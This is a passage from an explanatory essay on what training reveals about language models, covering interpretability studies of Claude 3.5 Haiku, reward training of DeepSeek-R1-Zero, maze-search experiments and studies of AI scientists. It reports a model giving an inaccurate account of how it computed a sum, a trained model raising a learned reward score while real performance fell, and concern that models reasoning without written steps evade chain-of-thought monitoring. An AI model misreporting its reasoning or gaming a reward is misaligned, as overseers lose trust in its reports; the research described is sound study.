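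In their second argument, they compare the sceptics to biologists who take the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that selection acts only on genes. Critics reply that genes have to work together in a genome and a body, and that it is the body that survives or dies. Explaining how DNA is copied does not explain how an organism is organised. Likewise, a model produces text one token at a time, but it chooses each token using relations among many earlier ones, and those relations make a paragraph coherent.

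Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact cannot explain why the first is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg. But the difference in their training data, which is also a fact about their origin, explains it very well. The example shows that "trained to predict the next token" is a very incomplete description of a model's history. It is less effective against someone who thinks a fuller history would explain what the model does.

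### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the actual steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce a response. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model that the company released in October 2024. Individual units in such a network often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a single concept. For a particular prompt, they traced which features influenced which others to form a hypothesis about the steps, then tested it by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

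When the prompt was "36+59=", the model worked along two paths at the same time:

1. A rough path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "the sum is near 92".
2. An exact path combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produced "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results together gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The exact path amounts to addition on a clock with ten numbers. The model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. People also learn at school to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 to the tens column, but the model doesn't need to, because the rough path gives the approximate size of the answer.

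The features for adding 6 and 9 are also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model added 36 to 1959 and predicted 1995 as the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the features help to do the adding. It also shows that the model reuses part of one mechanism in very different settings, whereas Kumar and colleagues had suspected that language models might use separate mechanisms for adding pencils and adding chickens.

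The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced this longer exchange too, and found the same two paths as before. The model had learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, and it had acquired its own way of adding separately. Its answer was therefore a good description of how people add on paper and a poor one of what it had done. (People can be unreliable about this as well. Dunbar's biologists had mostly forgotten the analogies that helped them to their conclusions.)

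Alexander's example of carrying the one therefore fits what the model wrote better than what happened inside it. A model that writes out its steps may carry digits from one to the next, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not carry digits when it answered immediately.

Knowing how the model was trained would have helped a lot in predicting how it explains addition. Most written explanations describe carrying, so a system that learned from them would probably describe it too. The method the model actually uses is much harder to predict. The training text contains many sums, so a good predictor has to get them right, but it could do that equally well with a table of all the answers or the school method. The architecture gives a small hint, since the model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce its answer, and two short calculations side by side suit such a network. But carrying a single digit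 would not take many layers either, and the advantage of the two paths is easier to see once one knows about them.

### Planning a rhyme

In one case the training task suggested the wrong mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before it began the second. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

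To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break where the planning seemed to take place. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have failed to detect the planning.

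The finding shows that training a model to predict the next word need not prevent it from planning, although it does not refute the argument that such training can fail on some planning tasks. In hindsight, there was a reason to expect planning. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. But improvisation was also a plausible result of the same training, and it took an intervention to determine which explanation was right.

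### Where a line ends

An even better test is a case where the model does exactly what it was trained to do. Many texts on the internet have lines of a fixed width, and the model represents each line break as a token like any other. To predict the break, it has to work out whether the next word will fit. Suppose each line holds 40 characters, the current line has 35, and the next word is "mountain". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 44 characters, so the break should come first.

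This is easy for someone who can see the page, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens that vary in length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates the ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and compares it to the special senses of animals, such as echolocation in bats.

The model keeps a running count of the characters in the line by adding up the lengths of the tokens, much as a desert ant keeps a running sum of its journey. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve, just as different "place cells" in an animal's brain are active in different places. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can compare the count with the width of the line.

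Alexander offers a rough explanation of why the model uses a curve. Using a separate dimension for each possible count would take 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters. Using a single dimension, with a value that rises with the count, would make 61 and 62 hard to tell apart. A curve that winds through about six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts close together and clearly separates the others. The clock-face networks did something similar when they represented numbers as angles.

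Someone who knew that the training text included lines of fixed width could have predicted that a good model would learn to place line breaks. They could also have worked out that the model needs some record of the current line length, the usual line length and the length of the next word. Analysing the task therefore provides a substantial part of the explanation, but it doesn't predict the curve and the twisting. Other ways of storing and comparing the counts would satisfy the same training objective, and the argument for a compromise between one dimension and 100 came after the discovery.

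*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a 2026 project by T-Tech, ran similar tests on several models whose weights are public. It found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it placed line breaks, so an analyst predicting this behaviour would also have to consider the architecture and the data.

The result counts against the claim that a language model merely looks up which word usually comes next. The model is predicting the next token here, and it does so by counting characters and comparing lengths. Whether that counts as thinking depends partly on what one means by the word. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled", even though an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May of that year. A sceptic could reasonably argue that two parallel shortcuts are not what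 we mean by understanding addition, but that argument depends on knowing the mechanism, and the sceptic could not have made it from the training objective alone.

### A quarter of the prompts

These mechanisms are among the best results from looking inside language models, so they make researchers' understanding seem greater than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published examples where it succeeded. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their second network imitates the original imperfectly, so they have to add a term for everything it misses. They also took the model's attention patterns as given, so their method does not explain why the model passes information between particular tokens.

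The results are also specific to the model and task studied. Knowing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 does not explain how it answers a legal question, or how another model adds. Kelly remarks that a complete catalogue of such circuits would not be a theory of the whole model, just as a list of parts is not a theory of an engine.

Two leading research groups have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. A team at Google DeepMind that includes Neel Nanda, who worked out the clock-face method, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). His team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing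 how these interact. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

This gives some support to Lillicrap and Kording, who doubted that anyone would find a compact description of a network that had learned a complicated task. The support is limited because the teams also changed direction for practical reasons. Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why its models misbehave and to catch them doing it. A partial account of what influenced one decision may be enough for that.

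The change also doesn't mean that Anthropic is content to rely on what its models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who read only the written reasoning could therefore miss more of what leads to an answer, which he considers a reason to develop better ways to monitor a model's internal activity.

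## Models trained by reward to reason

After training language models to predict the next word, companies train many of them further with reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used this method for o1, which remained sensitive to the probability of its answers, but OpenAI published few details of the training. DeepSeek described its method fully enough for others to study, so its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test of how much we can learn about a model's reasoning from the reward used to train it.

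### A reward for the answer alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a base model, one that had only learned to predict text, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The researchers instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They scored it on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and the answer were between the right markers. The score did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

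The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, leaving aside the marks for format, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less so. If a right attempt contains a blunder but recovers from it, training reinforces the blunder as much as the recovery. If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

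Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer. It rechecked its work and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one attempt, it interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

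Someone who knew only the reward could have predicted that the model's answers would improve, and might have guessed that it would check its work more often, because checking catches mistakes. But the reward would have equally favored a model that made fewer mistakes to begin with. Other details depended on other parts of the model's history. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward did nothing to prevent this, and those were the main languages of the text it had learned from. The word "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages, but at step 8,200 the developers also doubled the maximum length of an answer, which left more room for reflection.

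### Habits the base model already had

DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model was trained on much written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave that base model 500 mathematics problems and found that it wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reward training. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but the answers in which it used them were not necessarily more accurate.

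Liu and colleagues also found a reason for the longer answers that is unrelated to better reasoning. The training formula divides each attempt's advantage by its length. If one wrong attempt has 500 tokens and another has 5,000, each token in the longer one is discouraged a tenth as much, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well. Knowing how the model was trained did help explain its behaviour here, but the relevant fact was a detail of the algorithm that knowing the reward would not have revealed.

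*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two models started at a similar low level and had the same reward training, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at 30.

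Gandhi and colleagues suspected that four habits explained the difference: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already had these habits to some extent before the reward training, and Llama mostly lacked them. To test the idea, they trained Llama on a few worked examples that showed the habits, then gave it the same reward training. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Examples that showed the habits but had wrong answers worked equally well. Examples with meaningless placeholders instead of reasoning did not help, and Llama's score stayed at 30 to 35 per cent.

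This is strong evidence that the reward mainly strengthened habits that were already there, at least in these models. When the examples contained all four habits, only checking and backtracking increased during reward training, and the other two declined. Both models had the same reward, so no one could have predicted from the reward alone which of them would improve.

In some cases even the correctness of the reward hardly matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. The training formula may have amplified a useful tendency to write computer code, or the test may have been in its training data. Given the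 first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8 per cent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reward training to successive checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. Early checkpoints hardly improved with any reward, later ones improved only with true rewards, and some of the latest also improved with random rewards.

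### One attempt or hundreds

If reward training only makes existing abilities more reliable, a base model should be able to solve the same problems when it has enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

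pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. It solves 5 per cent of the problems at the first attempt but about 96 per cent within 64 attempts. If reward training raises the chance to 60 per cent on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, the trained model solves 30 per cent at the first attempt but never more than 50 per cent, however many attempts it makes.

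In all of Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. A model can reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to school problems it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning.

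*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. The trained model got 29 problems right that the base model got wrong, though the base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. But a much longer run of 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent even under lenient marking, so reward training can do more than improve the format of answers.

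Critics of Yue's conclusion point out that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and finds that the reward promotes correct reasoning by this measure. Yue's own check of the reasoning partly answers the criticism, but it covered only a few dozen problems.

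*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a more basic reply. It argues that better performance on simple steps can produce complex solutions the base model effectively never reached. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve it about 12 per cent of the time. Whether to call this a new ability or a strengthened one is then largely a question of wording.

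Experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained by reward on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and could build solutions with unfamiliar structures. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had already seen two-part chains of calculations learned through reward training to solve chains of three to five parts. A model that hadn't seen two-part examples didn't improve, although it could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills and almost none on most problems that needed a new strategy. Each study rewarded correct answers, and nobody could have predicted these limits from that reward.

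The best account of what reward training changes comes from an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which used 120 AIME problems. A base model with 4 billion weights wrote the text, but wherever its reward-trained counterpart preferred a different next token, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. They did this at about 4 per cent of positions, and accuracy rose from 10 to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from reward training. Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, because the base model's text remained more varied.

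The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with that word and write the rest itself, it achieved 35 per cent of the trained model's gain. Most of the rest of the gain came from choices later in the answer, and inserting words such as "wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce their effect. The benefit therefore depends on what the model writes at particular points, and cannot come just from sounding thoughtful.

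### Retrieval, or reasoning as people do it

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks people are wrong to treat this text as a record of reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could see this from the reasoning OpenAI had released for its model's May 2026 proof, which solved the famous unit distance problem.

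Kambhampati bases several of his claims on how the models were produced. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward usually ignores the written steps, so nothing requires those steps to be valid. This is correct, but the steps may still be valid, because a reward for right answers would also favour valid steps if they were the easiest way to get those answers. He and his co-authors also argue that spreading the final reward equally over all the tokens encourages long answers whether or not the length helps. This claim is more secure because, like Liu's, it follows from the formula.

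Two other claims are weaker. Kambhampati told Quanta that it makes no sense for a model trained in this way to describe its reasoning before it gives a solution, because describing the steps is much harder for it than guessing the solution. That may be true of easy problems. In a long calculation, though, a model has only a fixed number of layers with which to produce each token, and writing down intermediate results lets it use them later. The position paper also argues that "aha" cannot mark a sudden realisation, because a model has no internal state that could change, and the only difference afterwards is one more word in the text. But a model's internal values can represent things it has not yet written, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it planned a rhyme. They might also represent that an earlier step was wrong, though someone would have to look inside the model to find out.

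Bubeck's evidence is that the model succeeds and that its reasoning reads like a person's. He does not rely on its training or on an experiment on the mechanism. The model's success is impressive but doesn't show how it succeeds. The resemblance to human reasoning is hard to assess because, according to Quanta, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text would resemble human reasoning whether or not the model reasons like a person, since it learned from what people wrote. A model can also describe its own method incorrectly. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, but it had used a different one.

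The two men disagree less about what the models can do. Kambhampati calls these "wondrous times" and accepts that the written steps improve the answers. His considered position is that the steps need not have a meaning people can rely on, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they never have one.

### Searches from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's best evidence comes from experiments that his group designed so that a program could check every written step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving its path, a model wrote out a search in the style of A*, a standard method that explores the most promising squares first. A* ranks each square by

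f = steps taken to reach it + estimated steps left to the goal

where the estimate is the distance across plus the distance up or down, ignoring walls. A square 3 steps from the start and at least 4 from the goal scores 7, and A* explores it before a square that scores 9.

Some models learned from 500,000 mazes with correct searches. Others learned from the same mazes and the same correct paths, but the researchers had swapped the searches around, so that each maze came with the search for a different one. The percentages are for models tested on the kind of maze they had trained on and on caves made by a different program:

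| Training mazes | Written search in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they usually did better than the models trained on correct ones. Few people would have predicted this from the training. If the searches helped by teaching a method, irrelevant ones should have been no better than none. Accuracy was lowest when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the searches. They suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one, though the experiment doesn't show what the models do with the pattern.

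They then applied the kind of reward training DeepSeek used. For the model trained on correct searches through mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid searches fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. This fits Kambhampati's point that the reward does nothing to keep the steps valid. But the reward does not necessarily make the searches deteriorate. In the model trained on mazes without loops, about 98 per cent of the searches behind correct answers were still valid after the same training.

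According to Quanta Magazine, an earlier study from New York University, published in 2024, showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of reasoning. William Merrill, who co-wrote the study, concluded that nothing guarantees that the chain has to be meaningful. Gandhi's placeholders, by contrast, did not help Llama on Countdown. Extra tokens can therefore be enough for some models on some tasks, but this doesn't mean that the content of the written steps never matters.

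In 2025 a group from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied larger models that reason in ordinary language. They measured how much individual steps influenced the answers of leading open models to mathematics questions. They found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal causal effect, and that removing half of them barely reduced performance. This is a good reason not to read the text as a list of things the model needed to work out, but the other 40 to 70 per cent of the steps did have more than a minimal effect. Similarly, in Zhang's experiment, changing one token in 25 nearly doubled the base model's accuracy.

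Some of the steps are probably just repetition. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, often returns to problem setups it has already explored, and that thinking beyond a certain length can make its answers worse. A reward for the final answer does little to discourage this as long as the answer is still right.

It is not known how much of this holds for the best models of late 2026. The maze models had about 380 million weights. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they further trained Qwen3-8B on the same mazes, but that is still a small model. Every researcher Quanta spoke to accepted that negative findings about small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Bubeck dismisses one well-known critique, by researchers at Apple, as the result of a training quirk that models from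 GPT-5.5 onwards don't share. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' unedited reasoning.

### How AI models investigate

Reasoning models can produce new mathematics, such as OpenAI's proof about unit distances. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics. Even if these models are only retrieving, they can evidently combine what they retrieve into arguments nobody had found before.

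Reward training gives some reason to expect success in mathematics, since a program can check a proof and reward it. Progress will probably be slower in research where no program can distinguish a good result from a poor one. DeepSeek-AI makes a similar point about writing, for which a reliable reward is hard to construct. If another model assigns the score, the model in training may find ways to raise it without doing better work. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the score from such a model tended to rise while performance on programming problems got worse.

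The reward is a less certain guide to how a model will do research. R1-Zero learned to reconsider its first attempts because doing so earned more reward, and that habit might carry over to research. But Yue and Zhang both found that reward training narrows the range of solutions a model produces, so a model might instead keep returning to the same few ideas. Researchers have to watch models investigate to find out which happens.

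In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses. In one of these, the model had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and watching for colour changes, using a limited amount of the sample.

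The researchers labelled each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and recorded how the steps were connected:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
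| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Changing the software that manages the models' tools made very little difference. Giving a model the first steps of a successful run helped with the procedural tasks, but for tasks that required hypotheses, the model needed almost the whole solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the models do not adapt their reasoning to the task. Their figures suggest some adaptation, since the models ignored evidence in 82 per cent of the procedural runs and 60 per cent of the runs that required hypotheses. The study also did not test human scientists on the same tasks, and the biologists whom Dunbar recorded were slow to revise their theories too. The labels are based on what the models wrote, so if written steps are an unreliable guide to what happens inside a model, it may have used evidence that it never mentioned,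 or mentioned evidence that it did not use. The low success rates are harder to explain in these ways. Even the best combination of model and software solved fewer than 60 per cent of the hardest problems about ions and molecular structures.

A model rewarded for correct results should leave hypotheses untested when its guesses are likely to be right, because testing takes effort and earns no reward. The same reward should encourage testing when guesses are often wrong. Yet in the tasks that required hypotheses, 63 per cent of runs contained untested ones, more than in the study as a whole. The study can't show whether reward training caused this, partly because GPT-4o came out before companies began training models to reason in this way. All three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

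More recently, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of the hypotheses themselves. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, they gave AI agents real data from 14 scientific fields and asked them to propose the mechanism behind it. They judged each proposal by what it implied about conditions the agent had not seen, which is a better test than whether it sounds plausible. The proposals fell well short of the actual mechanisms.

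*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tried to improve the process by requiring an agent to record each hypothesis, how probable it seemed beforehand, and how the evidence changed that probability. An agent without this protocol tested hypotheses and moved on to new ones, never stating what it now believed. With the protocol, the agent reached a definite verdict on every hypothesis in three materials-science tasks, most often "supported". As the study acknowledges, the agent may have given high initial probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough to overturn them.
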